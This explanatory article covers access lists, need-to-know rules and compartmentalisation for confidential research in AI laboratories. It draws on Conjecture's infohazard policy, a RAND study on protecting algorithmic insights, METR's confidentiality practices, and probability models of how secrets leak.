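# Access control and lists of named people for confidential projects in AI laboratories

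## Why secret projects keep a list of who knows

An access list names the people whom an organisation allows to know a project's confidential content. Armed forces and intelligence services have long kept such lists, and some laboratories that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now keep them for research that they hide even from most of their own staff. A famous early example is the BIGOT list of the Second World War, which named the people cleared to know the plans for the Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944. People on the list were called "Bigots". The word's origin is uncertain. It may be a reversal of "TO GIB", which was stamped on the orders of staff bound for North Africa through Gibraltar in 1942. It may instead be short for "British Invasion of German Occupied Territory", although the word already appears on a map for the 1943 landing in Sicily. American intelligence agencies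 still use the term for the list of people allowed to know about a particular operation.

Neither rank nor a security clearance was enough to put someone on the list. A junior officer once kept King George VI out of a ship's intelligence centre because he had not been told that the king was a Bigot, as people on the list were called. A clearance is a finding, based on a person's record, debts and loyalties, that they are trustworthy enough to be considered for secrets. But an officer who schedules convoys in the Pacific may be entirely reliable and still have no use for the names of the Normandy beaches. Under the rule of need to know, a person may learn a secret only if their own work requires it, and whoever is responsible for the secret must decide whether it does.

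The need-to-know rule would be hard to apply one fact at a time, so organisations group related confidential information into compartments, each with its own boundary and access list. OpenAI staff have called theirs "tents". Once the responsible person has approved a newcomer and added their name to the list, someone briefs the newcomer on the rules and the content. The newcomer is then "read in". When the work ends, the person is debriefed, loses access, and acknowledges the duties that continue.

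Suppose that 200 people in an organisation hold clearances, and that it runs ten secret projects with 15 people on each. If a clearance were enough to get access to any project, all 200 people could learn every secret, and one careless or disloyal person could give away all ten. With compartments, which limit each secret to the people on that project, the same person could usually give away only one. The drawback is lost help and duplicated work, because a colleague who could have solved a problem in an afternoon may not be allowed to know about it.

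### Those who may know, those who can look and those who do know

Every secret project involves three groups of people. The first is the people on the access list, who are allowed to know the secret. The second is the people who can look at the project's material because of their permissions, the settings that decide which accounts can open which files and systems. The third is the people who actually know the secret, and no system can show who they all are. The three groups should have the same members but seldom do, and they can diverge without anyone breaking a rule.

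The people named on a project's list may not be the same as the people who can open its files or the people who know about it. When a researcher moves to another team, the project lead may remove the name from the list without anyone telling the administrator, so the account can still open the project's folder a year later. If the lead adds a new member on Monday and the account doesn't work until Thursday, a colleague may send the main document by chat in the meantime, where a different and larger group can find it. A system administrator may be able to open everything without being on any list. Other people may know about the project without ever having opened a file, because they sat at the next desk or discussed the idea over lunch before anyone thought of making it secret.

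The laboratory can shrink only two of these groups. A manager can take a name off the list, and an administrator can close a folder to an account in a minute, but neither can make anyone forget. Apart from failing memories, the group of people who know about the project only grows. A list that omits former members therefore shows fairly well who may attend next week's meeting, but it leaves out people who could explain the project to a competitor.

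One reason to keep a written list, even when a small team could remember the names, is that it limits how far the secret spreads. If someone has to add a name before a new person is told, then somebody has decided to admit that person and can be asked about it. Without that step, people make small exceptions, each of them sensible, until forty people know without anyone having decided that so many should.

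In their daily work, members use the list to check which colleagues they may discuss the project with. A researcher who does not know who is allowed to hear about it has to guess, and may tell someone who should not know or say nothing to someone whose advice the project needs.

The list also helps after a leak. It gives an investigator a place to start and offers people who were never on it some protection from suspicion. But it shows only who was supposed to know, and the source may be someone who was not listed, such as an administrator or a person at the next desk. The list is also worth stealing, because it shows an adversary whom to approach.

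### Why AI laboratories need more than locked files

The most closely guarded object in an AI laboratory is often a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A laboratory can encrypt the file that holds them, keep it on a few machines and watch for the large transfer that a theft over the network would involve. Good control of permissions provides most of the protection that weights need, because a person who knows all about them but cannot copy them does not have the model.

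Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, that an insight usually can't be isolated in a single file, because parts of it lie in source code, documentation, messages, experimental systems and the heads of the staff. Some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a colleague's screen. A rival who hears that a certain change to the training method works, and roughly why, may avoid months of failed experiments without touching the laboratory's computers.

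The RAND team counted 44 ways of attacking such information, in nine categories, and concluded that computer security alone cannot protect it. The central principle of their scheme is compartmentalisation, which means keeping complete insights in few places, admitting only people who need them, and separating areas of knowledge more firmly as the expected adversary gets stronger. The lower levels of protection mostly extend what well-run companies already do, including limiting access to people who need to know. Formal classification and compartments begin at the third of five levels. The scheme describes the protection that a given insight would probably require against a given class of adversary, and leaves each organisation to decide which of its insights warrant it.

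File permissions control who can open a file, but they can't stop someone from sharing an insight that is simple enough to explain in conversation. To keep such an insight secret, the people who know it must tell only those on the access list, so they need to know who is on it.

### Conjecture's policy and what became of it

Conjecture, a small company in London, tried to write this down for AI research four years before the RAND study. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Someone studying how a model works to make it safer may find a way to make it more capable, and the founders thought that faster progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was itself the danger. They called such findings "infohazards", a word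 that others also use for information that harms whoever hears it. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, covered only information that speeds up AGI, not embarrassing facts or other risks to the company's reputation.

Conjecture's policy has three levels. Staff may share "secret" information only with specific individuals, "private" information only with members of certain groups, and "public" information with anyone, though with some discretion. The policy acknowledges that the boundaries of these groups will sometimes be vague, because nobody has time to record every exchange of ideas with friendly organisations, and asks staff to prefer "secret" or "public". Each secret needs an "access document" that lists exactly who knows it, which can include people outside the company.

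Conjecture's design makes sense given the three groups above. Staff were to move everything already written about a secret project into a folder or repository that only people on the project's list could open. If a private project later became secret, someone was to contact everyone who already had the information, where feasible, and add them to the list. Those who would not keep working on the project went into a separate list of people who still knew about it. But the list was meant both to record who knew the secret and to determine who could be told, and these match only if everyone follows the rules. Conjecture also wanted staff to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, because writing leaves traces. If the list was wrong, there would be no computer log of those conversations to correct it.

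Conjecture mainly wanted to prevent leaks, especially accidental ones, and left defending against spies to later security policies. It warned staff against bragging to romantic partners and against sharing documents whose editing history still contained deleted passages. Most of its employees were young immigrants who socialized largely with their colleagues, and the company reasoned that stressed or isolated people are more likely to talk. One remedy it considered was adding a trusted friend to the compartment for support, with a general idea of the project but none of the technical detail. A list helps prevent such leaks because honest people who want to keep a secret need to know who else is allowed to know it, though it does not hinder a spy who is already on it.

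Conjecture gave three reasons for publishing its policy. It wanted outsiders to be able to shame it if it broke its own rules, it hoped that organisations with similar policies could speak to each other more freely, and it expected others to improve on the draft. Anyone who deliberately broke the policy, including senior leaders, would be dismissed immediately, and the company asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements. Little could be enforced between organisations, so the company relied on alignment being a small field in which a known leaker would permanently lose their reputation. The copy on its website, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), differs only slightly from the first version. Both have a coordinator who can see every access list and has the final say on additions. The website copy gives job titles for most of the coordinator's chain of deputies,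 while the first version gave only first names.

Four months later, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the company's first eight months, that the policy was binding on all employees and that many people and organisations had praised it. However, no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and they knew of only one that had done so privately. They did not report whether any secrets had leaked or how the lists had worked in practice. A reader of the original post had asked for a progress report after six months, noting the irony that an honest one might itself leak something. The policy is therefore good evidence of how a laboratory thought such rules should look, but it provides very little evidence that they keep secrets.

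In June 2023 critics published a long, hostile assessment of Conjecture, in which the policy was a minor item. They considered it a fairly standard way to divide up research, similar to those used by hedge funds and classified programmes, but stricter than they would recommend. They raised two serious objections. First, the coordinator was Leahy, the chief executive, so only he could see all of the company's work, and the staff might not know enough to judge whether Conjecture was adding to the risks it had set out to reduce. Second, the policy was only an internal rule that Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn, and the critics doubted that it would hold under commercial pressure. They also complained that Conjecture was using the policy to justify withholding details of its new research programme, so outsiders could not judge whether the programme was any good.

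Conjecture dismissed the assessment as a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. Some of the assessment rested on private conversations that readers could not check, but anyone can derive the objection about the chief executive from the published rules. A commenter had raised a milder form of that objection in 2022, arguing that a leader who alone holds every secret has nobody to think the strategy through with, and suggested that two people should know everything. The critics were unsure how much the concentration of knowledge mattered, given how much Conjecture was then keeping from its own staff.

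In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing, and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. The heaviest penalty in Conjecture's policy is dismissal, which is no threat to people whose employer is closing. They still know what they learned on its secret projects, and their silence now depends on their own discretion, their concern for their reputations and any duties that survive in the agreements they signed.

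## Deciding what information is confidential

An access list names the people a researcher may talk to about a confidential project, but it doesn't specify which facts are confidential. Someone must also define those in writing, clearly enough that a tired engineer can apply the definition while writing a message. "Anything sensitive" is too vague, because two people can disagree about what is sensitive and both believe they followed the rule. A usable definition includes a general description, borderline examples, a rule for cases the examples don't cover, and the name of someone to ask.

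### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues needed such a definition for their July 2026 RAND study. They consulted 20 specialists in security engineering, hardware, software, AI research and AI safety, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The specialists judged which ways of stealing an insight were feasible for adversaries of different strengths, and whether particular defences would stop them. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, then compared the scores for attack and defence to find where their draft standards were too weak or too strict. They also searched the literature and took comments on the draft.

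Most of the 44 ways of stealing an insight come from an earlier RAND study of model weights. Six are new, and nearly all of them work because a person can say an insight aloud or leave it on a screen. For example, a former employee might remember it, a friendly stranger might coax it out of someone, or a passenger might read it over a researcher's shoulder. The scores are based on the judgement of 20 invited people, not on a count of real leaks.

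Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as pieces of know-how that are "novel" and "materially improve" AI systems, for example by making them more efficient or easier to deploy. They sort these insights by stage. Training-time insights include new model architectures, better ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. Post-training insights improve an existing model, for example by training it further on people's ratings of its answers. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it. The definition covers both the idea and its implementation. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and computing power. It also excludes public machine-learning knowledge, unless someone has packaged that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

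Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, how many people have access to it, the medium that holds it, and how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. A trick that someone can explain in two sentences leaks more easily than a pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. More people can leak an insight that engineers, administrators and contractors all need. The medium, which may be source code, slides or an expert's memory, determines which methods of theft will work. Some training tricks leave no visible trace in the product, but anyone who uses a model that reasons before it answers can see that it does so.

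An insight is also more attractive to a thief if it is transferable, meaning that it works on many kinds of model and hardware, and if it has a long shelf life, meaning that it stays valuable for a long time before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it. RAND cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, stealing a technique that halves training costs gives a rival about as much as eight months of the field's ordinary progress, and stealing one that saves 20 per cent gives about two and a half months. This conversion is crude, but a laboratory can use it to rank its insights before spending money on protecting them.

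Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so a ranking of information by value will not match a ranking by difficulty of protection. For example, the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, was compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

### Conjecture's five examples

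Words such as "novel" and "materially" are open to interpretation, so Conjecture gave its staff five examples of information to treat as dangerous. The first three are code that trains networks faster, a new technique that does so, and a new specific theory that leads to such techniques. The other two are the fact that Conjecture has used, built or deployed a published technique for training networks faster, and the fact that it is interested in doing so. RAND's definition would not cover the published technique itself. Conjecture kept its choice of technique secret because news that a capable laboratory had chosen it would draw attention to the idea.

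The fifth example is the hardest to defend. Suppose that researchers have published 100 techniques for faster training and that five of them work at large scale. A laboratory with fairly good judgement takes an interest in 21, including two of the five. A rival who learns that the laboratory is interested in a particular technique can raise its estimate of the chance that the technique works from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. The laboratory then tests all 21 and deploys three, the two that work and one that it has misjudged. A rival who learns that the laboratory has deployed a particular technique can raise the estimate to about 67 per cent. Under these invented but plausible numbers, a rival gains much more from learning what the laboratory has deployed than from learning what it is interested in.

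Interest in a technique is also much harder to hide, because researchers show it whenever they question a speaker, email a paper's author for the code or advertise a job. If they talk freely about 79 of the techniques and say nothing about the other 21, outsiders can infer which ones interest the laboratory. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, including some that their developers have not released, similarly warns its staff that confirming they do not have access to something helps the listener work out what they do have. To hide its interests, a laboratory would have to stop its researchers from discussing any published training technique with outsiders, and they would lose a good deal of ordinary scientific conversation. A better rule would require staff to keep quiet about published techniques that the laboratory has deployed or spent a lot of money testing, and let them show curiosity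 about the rest.

All five examples are about training speed. They do not cover a way to get much better answers from an existing model, which could matter just as much. Conjecture's policy also says that any new project that could "conceivably" lead to progress in capabilities should start as secret. But an unofficial note kept with the policy allowed staff to discuss an idea openly if it would help alignment and was unlikely to boost capabilities. A careful employee could read the policy as covering nearly everything and the note as exempting much of it. Adding examples from post-training and deployment, including a few that are plainly not secret, would help more than rewording the rules.

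### Everything related, or only what is on the list

Conjecture treats all information related to a secret project as secret unless the project's members have listed it as releasable. Under the opposite rule, only listed items would be secret, and members could discuss everything else.

Conjecture's rule fails because it is unclear what counts as "related" to a project. Suppose a member of a secret training project hits a bug in a public software library and wants help from a colleague outside the project. The bug is related to the project, at least in the sense that the member found it while working on the project. A member who reads the rule strictly might struggle alone for two days, while another might ask for help, judging that the rule wasn't meant to cover this case. Once people have made several exceptions of that kind, they are following their own rules. Conjecture tells them to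 ask the project lead or the coordinator when in doubt, but this works only if doubts are rare enough for those two people to answer them.

The opposite rule, that only listed information is confidential, fails when a project learns something new. For example, a team might find that its method also works on a kind of model that nobody had thought to try. If the list dates from the project's first week, it won't include this finding, so a member who mentions it at lunch breaks no rule. Adding the finding to the list afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure. The list also has to describe each secret well enough for people to recognise it, so it isn't safe to show to anyone outside the project.

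For a secret project, saying too little is usually better than saying too much, because members can release more later but cannot take back a fact that has escaped. The rule then depends on having enough releasable information, written before anyone needs it. Under Conjecture's policy, the members must agree to each item and record it in the access document, and the coordinator has no special right to release more. The item then becomes "private", so members may share it with the agreed groups but may not publish it. A reader of the policy suggested preparing approved statements that members could check for indirect leaks and rehearse, since "I can't talk about that" is often a poor answer. METR similarly gives staff standard responses to sensitive questions, and new recruits practise them in live mock questioning.

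Members should check whether facts that are safe to release individually would reveal too much together. For example, a rival may be able to work out roughly what a project is by combining "Eight people work on it", "it has the large cluster until March" and "two of them came from the data team", though each is harmless alone. General remarks can also leak information. METR asks its staff to avoid statements such as "No lab currently has anything close" to a given ability, because an evaluator who has seen unreleased models may be drawing on what they saw. It also warns staff about event titles that appear on the displays outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

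A short list of secret items is practical for facts that all staff handle, such as office plans or customer names, because everyone can read the list without learning much from it.

### Repositories, projects and ideas

The definition also needs to specify whether "secret" applies to a whole code repository, a project or a single idea. Conjecture preferred repositories and projects, because ideas are hard to keep track of and people find one secret easier to keep than a hundred. The company accepted that this would make more information secret than necessary in order to keep the number of secrets small.

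Setting access by project leaves researchers less to remember than setting it by idea. Suppose a researcher knows 30 ideas from one project and has 14 colleagues on it. If each idea has its own access list, the researcher must remember 420 answers about who may hear what. If one list covers the whole project, the researcher only has to remember that those 14 colleagues may hear all of it. With a separate list for each idea, people will guess, however good the lists are.

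Controlling access by whole project causes problems when someone needs only one fact. In a RAND scenario by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a company has a cheaper recipe for training models, and a researcher on the data team needs to know how the savings depend on the data. Rather than reveal the whole secret or refuse her, the recipe's owners give her a summary of that relationship. The access list can therefore cover the whole project while its members classify individual pieces of information within it.

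A project is worth splitting into compartments when a group of people will need one part of it for months and have no use for the rest. A boundary is in the wrong place if half the staff need information from the other side every week. RAND suggests several possible boundaries, including between model architecture and data processing, between research prototypes and production systems, and between present capabilities and future plans. It leaves the number of compartments to each organisation.

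### How many grades

Conjecture's three levels grade information by its audience, and since the company discouraged the middle one, in practice it wanted two.

METR had six confidentiality levels in February 2026, from public to "internally siloed", and its published account describes mainly these two. The "internally siloed" level covers information about unreleased models, including their capabilities, when they are evaluated and which developer made them. Only the researchers directly involved may have this information, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". Unlike Conjecture's policy, METR's scheme also covers funding, policy work and its relationships with laboratories. Because six levels are a lot to remember, METR puts the level at the start of document and chat channel names, where staff can see it as they type.

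The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI laboratories, has a scheme of five sensitivity levels. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, assigns a level to every position in the organisation, from ordinary corporate access at the bottom to the custodians of model weights at the top. In a forum comment in January 2026, a contributor who posts as luiscosio had instead described the levels as labels for assets such as weights, training data and evaluation sets. Under the draft standard, the level determines how thoroughly the organisation vets and monitors the person in a position. It does not help that person decide which facts they may repeat, so a laboratory that adopted the scheme would still need to grade its information.

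American military programmes classify information item by item. A security classification guide lists facts about a system, such as its range, its weak points or its existence. For each fact, it gives a level, a reason, and the date or event that ends its classification. The three levels (confidential, secret and top secret) correspond to the damage that disclosure would do to national security. An official with special authority approves the guide and everyone else consults it, so engineers do not have to judge the damage themselves. The guide is useful only while someone keeps it up to date, which is harder in a field where a research group may change its methods every month.

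Another confidentiality level is worth adding only if staff would handle its contents differently. Two levels are effectively the same if both require staff to encrypt the information and tell only the people on the list. Most laboratories could start with Conjecture's three levels if they replace the "fuzzy" middle group with named teams.

### Raising and lowering a grade

When it is unclear how confidential something is, governments favour the lower classification, whereas Conjecture favoured secrecy. The Tasmanian Government's *infosec 2 protecting official information* asks agencies to use the lowest reasonable classification, and the 2009 US executive order on classified information requires the lower level when there is significant doubt. At Conjecture, anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator had to justify a refusal. The company reasoned that information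 cannot be made secret again once it is public. This is a good reason to start with a high level of secrecy, but only if the laboratory lowers it once the reason for it no longer applies.

Conjecture's policy made it difficult to reduce a project's secrecy. A secret project could become private only if the coordinator and every project member agreed. A private project could be published only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The first version of the policy mentioned four people the company was considering as trusted outsiders, but neither published version names anyone who had accepted the role.

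A reader pointed out that under this rule a secret becomes harder to downgrade as more people learn it. If each member independently has a 95 per cent chance of approving a sensible change, a team of five will agree unanimously 77 per cent of the time, a team of 15 only 46 per cent, and a team of 30 only 21 per cent. Another reader proposed giving the decision to one person, perhaps with a veto for a fixed number of members. The same reader thought that a coordinator should give a view within five working days and start any agreed change within two weeks of the request.

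Under Conjecture's policy, anyone who wants to make an existing project secret must justify the change to the project lead or the coordinator. The policy advises particular care with information already in circulation, because trying to hide it may draw more attention to it.

A laboratory could combine these ideas by letting any member immediately raise a secret's grade for a few days while the coordinator decides whether to keep the higher grade. The project lead could lower a grade after giving members a week to object, and the coordinator would settle any dispute. Each secret should also have a review date based on how long it is likely to remain valuable. Conjecture planned to check its access documents every quarter, which is about right for a training trick whose advantage may last less than a year.

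### What the law asks of a definition

In the United States, a laboratory that defines confidential information too loosely can also lose legal protection for it. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The measures need not be perfect, but a company that lets its whole staff read a document will struggle to show that it took any.

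In *Double Eagle Alloys v. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2025, a metals distributor lost without a trial because it had not identified its trade secrets clearly enough to separate them from ordinary business information. An employee had copied more than two thousand files to an external drive before leaving for a competitor. The distributor sued and described its secrets in broad categories, such as pricing and customer drawings.

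A laboratory can tell staff to treat "everything related to the project" as confidential, but that definition would be hard to defend in court. A laboratory that might sue also needs a dated inventory of its specific secrets. It should keep the inventory under the same access restrictions as the project, because the list would show a thief what to steal. Published techniques do not belong in the inventory, although an unusual combination of them may. No definition of confidential information can lawfully stop staff from reporting a crime to the authorities.

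### Grading a cheaper training recipe

The recipe in RAND's scenario lets a company reach a given level of capability with far less computing power than its competitors, and could save it hundreds of millions of dollars. Calling the whole recipe "secret" would leave the data team without the one fact it needs and everyone else with no way to mention the project. The grades below use Conjecture's three levels.

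| Part of the recipe | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Secret | A thief would have a working version, though it is too long to memorise |
| Settings | Secret | They may fit on one page, which someone could photograph or learn by heart |
| Full results | Secret | They reveal the size of the saving and which ingredients produce it |
| Summary of how the saving varies with the data | Private to the data team | The team needs it, and it does not describe the method |
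| Existence of the recipe | Secret at first | Rivals who know that such a saving is possible will look for it |
| Codename | Private to the company | Staff need a way to book rooms and machines |
| Published techniques that it uses | Public | Anyone can read about them, but the company's choice of them is secret |

The settings need more careful protection than the code, although they look less impressive, because someone can memorize twelve numbers without triggering the alarm that copying a large repository might set off. The results need to be split because a single graph can show both the fact that the data team needs and the size of the saving, which should stay confidential. Whoever prepares the summary should draw a new graph rather than crop the old one.

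A codename is safe to use openly only while it reveals nothing about the project. "Alpine", the codename in RAND's scenario, meets this test, but "Half-price" would hint at lower costs. The link between the name and the recipe stays secret, so an invitation to an Alpine meeting should not mention training costs.

The grade for the recipe's existence will probably change first. If the company releases a strong model at a price its rivals cannot explain, they will guess that it has found a cheaper way to train. The project lead can then make the recipe's existence releasable and keep the settings secret, since rivals can infer the saving from the price but not how the company achieved it.

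## Deciding who needs to know, and how many people to admit

Once a project's owners have settled what is secret, they have to choose who may learn it. Leahy and colleagues gave Conjecture's staff a short test: "Does this person need to know X? If not, don't say anything." The trouble is that almost anyone can pass it. Most colleagues would work a little better if they knew more, and a friendly project lead can describe nearly any benefit as a need. The test is harder to fudge if the lead has to answer more specific questions, in this order:

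1. What will this person do with the information, and when? "Contribute to the project" is too vague. "Choose which dataset to buy next month" is specific enough for someone else to check.
2. What will go wrong if they don't know? The answer may be a delay, a bad decision or a danger to somebody's safety.
3. Could someone who already knows the secret do the work instead?
4. Which part of the secret does the work require?
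5. Would an answer serve instead of the secret?

The last question resolves many requests that pass the first four. An executive who sets a budget usually needs only a cost and a date. An engineer who allocates machines needs to know how many the project will use and for how long, but not what runs on them. If an answer of that kind is enough, nobody has to join the access list. If it isn't, the lead has a written reason to give the other members when they are asked to approve the new name.

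Someone inside the project has to ask these questions for the candidate, because people can't argue that they need information they don't know exists.

### An answer instead of the secret

In a scenario that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND invented around the cheaper training recipe, a data-team researcher named Dr. Chen asks about the recipe's savings because her team is deciding which data to collect next. They describe how her request would be handled at an imaginary company with no compartments, and then at each of their five levels of security.

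| Protection | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | A colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
| Level 1 | She opens the other team's repository | The whole recipe |
| Level 2 | Her manager asks the other team's lead | A summary |
| Level 3 | A member of the recipe's compartment writes a summary, and the compartment's owner authorises a logged transfer | A summary |
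| Level 4 | Two members of the compartment approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark | A summary |
| Level 5 | An administrator who may not see technical content passes on the request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over by hand | A summary |

She learns roughly the same thing at level 2 and at every level above it. The step that keeps the recipe from her takes two short conversations and a page of writing, and requires no codewords or special software. The levels above 2 mainly protect the summary while it is being sent to her and stop an intruder on her team's systems from reaching the recipe.

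RAND wrote the scenario to explain its scheme, so it is not evidence that the scheme works. Dr. Chen's question is also unusually easy to settle with one answer, whereas a real researcher would read the answer and come back with a second question. The person writing the summary knows the recipe but may not know data well enough to see what the researcher needs. If the researcher asks every week, the answers together may eventually reveal the recipe, so whoever writes the summaries should keep the old ones and read them together before sending a new one. When the answers together do reveal the recipe, or when writing them takes longer than the work they support, the lead should add the researcher to the list.

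### How the risk grows with the list

Conjecture justified its short lists with a simple calculation. If each of *n* people independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, the chance that all of them keep it is *p*ⁿ. Leahy and colleagues calculated that, with 30 people, the chance that nobody leaks is 74 per cent if each person is 99 per cent reliable, 21 per cent if each is 95 per cent reliable, and 4 per cent if each is 90 per cent reliable.

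Conjecture chose those reliabilities as illustrations and did not measure them. No manager could tell a colleague who is 99 per cent reliable from one who is 95 per cent reliable, yet in a group of 30 that difference determines whether the secret will probably be kept.

A project lead can also use the formula to find the most people the project can admit while keeping the chance of secrecy it needs.

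| Reliability of each person | Most people for a 90% chance of no leak | Most people for a 50% chance of no leak |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 105 | 692 |
| 99% | 10 | 68 |
| 95% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 1 | 6 |

Few projects can run with two people, so a lead who believes the 95 per cent figure has to either accept that a leak is probable or reduce how much each person could reveal.

The formula also helps explain why lists grow. At 95 per cent reliability, the first person admitted adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a leak. The thirty-first adds only about 1 point, because the chance that one of the first thirty will leak is already 79 per cent. Suppose a lead admits anyone whose help seems worth 2 points of risk. The lead would reject such a candidate for any of the first 18 places but admit the same person as the nineteenth member. A lead who weighs each candidate separately will therefore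 admit people more readily as the list grows, and each decision will look sensible.

One way to correct for this is to set a ceiling before the project starts, when each added person still appears to raise the risk substantially, and to require anyone who wants to exceed it to argue for a higher one. Another is to count the expected number of leaks instead of the chance of at least one. Each new member who is 95 per cent likely to keep the secret adds 0.05 expected leaks, however long the list is. This measure is better if another leak would do further harm, for instance by reaching a different rival or by happening a year earlier than the first would have.

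### Splitting the secret

Dividing a project does little to prevent leaks but can greatly limit what they reveal. Suppose that 30 people each have a 5 per cent chance of leaking what they know. If they all know the whole secret, the chance that it leaks is 79 per cent. If they work in three groups of ten, and each group knows only its own third of the secret, the chance that somebody leaks something is still 79 per cent. But each group has a 40 per cent chance of leaking, so the chance that all three leak and reveal the whole secret is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent.

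Splitting a secret into three parts works only if each part is worth much less than the whole. An outsider who learns the one technique that produces most of the savings may not need the other two parts.

The benefit also shrinks quickly when some people know all three parts. Adding one such person, such as the project lead or a coordinator like Conjecture's, raises the chance of losing everything from 6 to 11 per cent. With three the chance is 20 per cent, and with five it is 28 per cent, so those five account for far more of the risk than the 30 people in the groups. A laboratory that divides a project should therefore be stricter about who knows all the parts than about who joins a group. At RAND's highest level, nobody in one of the most sensitive compartments may belong to another at the same time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI research,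 where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

### How far to trust the arithmetic

The formula assumes that people are independent, equally reliable and unaffected by time. All three assumptions are false, and they distort the result in different directions.

Colleagues share managers, habits and grievances, so their chances of leaking aren't independent. Suppose a lead thinks the laboratory is equally likely to be careful, with each person 99 per cent reliable, or careless, with each person 91 per cent reliable. The average is still 95 per cent. But the chance that all 30 people keep the secret rises from 21 to 40 per cent, because a careful laboratory would probably keep it. The chance that three separate groups of ten all leak also rises, from 6 to 11 per cent, because carelessness would affect every group. Compartments therefore protect less well against a cause that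 affects the whole staff.

People who share a conviction may also leak together, and if they work in different compartments but confide in the same outsider, that outsider can put the parts together. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. According to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026), they were safety researchers who had allegedly given confidential material to the same outside safety organisation. OpenAI has not disclosed what the material was, so the public can't tell whether it came from one project or several.

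People also differ in how reliable they are. If each of 30 members is 99 per cent likely to keep a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 74 per cent. If one of them is instead as likely to talk as not, the chance falls to 37 per cent. That one person adds as much risk as 69 careful ones. Refusing to admit one known gossip therefore does more good than halving the list, though project leads may find it more awkward.

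Conjecture's policy notes that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, but its calculation doesn't include time. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), published in PLOS ONE, presents a model that does. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have been exposed long ago. In his model, each person who knows the secret has a small chance *p* of exposing it in any year. With *N* people, the yearly rate of exposure is *r* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance of at least one exposure within *t* years is 1 − *e*⁻ʳᵗ.

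To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed the American surveillance programme PRISM after about six years. Peter Buxtun revealed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, 25 years after it had become plainly unethical. Frederic Whitehurst revealed bad forensic science at the FBI, which had ignored his warnings for six years. Grimes assumed that each secret was at least 50 per cent likely to have come out by the time it did. This gave minimum values for *p* of about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lowest value, roughly 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years, or 125 people for a century, with a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

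The lowest estimate gives a risk of about 0.1 per cent for an access list of 30 people over ten years, and the highest gives about 7 per cent. Conjecture's figures imply 26 to 96 per cent. These ranges are so far apart that at least one set of figures must be badly wrong for this purpose.

Much of it comes from how Grimes counted the people who knew. He used 30,000 for PRISM, the entire staff of the National Security Agency, and about 500 for the FBI, its entire forensic staff. He chose these high counts deliberately, to favour the imagined conspirators. But only 28 FBI analysts worked on the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. Replacing 500 with 28 raises the minimum value of *p* to about 0.4 per cent a year, and the ten-year risk for a list of 30 from 7 to 71 per cent. Neither headcount is right, since Whitehurst's complaints covered much more than hair comparisons, but a laboratory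 can't decide how far to trust its staff from a model whose result depends so heavily on a guess.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes the headcount one of his main objections. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), he also points out that all three cases came to light. Nobody can count the secrets that never did, so a sample of exposed ones may make people seem more likely to leak than they are. Grimes had conceded this was possible, but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. The two errors do bias the estimate in opposite directions, but there is no way to check which is larger.

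Hagen also discusses an argument by another philosopher, M Dentith, that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator, because each worked near the wrongdoing, discovered it and objected. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly reply that they were still insiders at their institutions. For a laboratory, this means that *n* should include everyone in a position to find out, such as an administrator who can open the project's folder, even if they are not on the list.

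The cases are also a poor match for a training recipe. All three whistleblowers acted because they thought something wrong was going on. A recipe that saves computing power gives the people who know it little reason for moral protest, but it could be worth a lot of money to a competitor. Grimes also counts a secret as exposed only when the public finds out, and Hagen observes that rumours and even confessions often fail to convince the public. A rival laboratory needs much less evidence, since one engineer can hear a rumour and test it. On the other hand, a laboratory needs to keep its recipe secret only until the field catches up.

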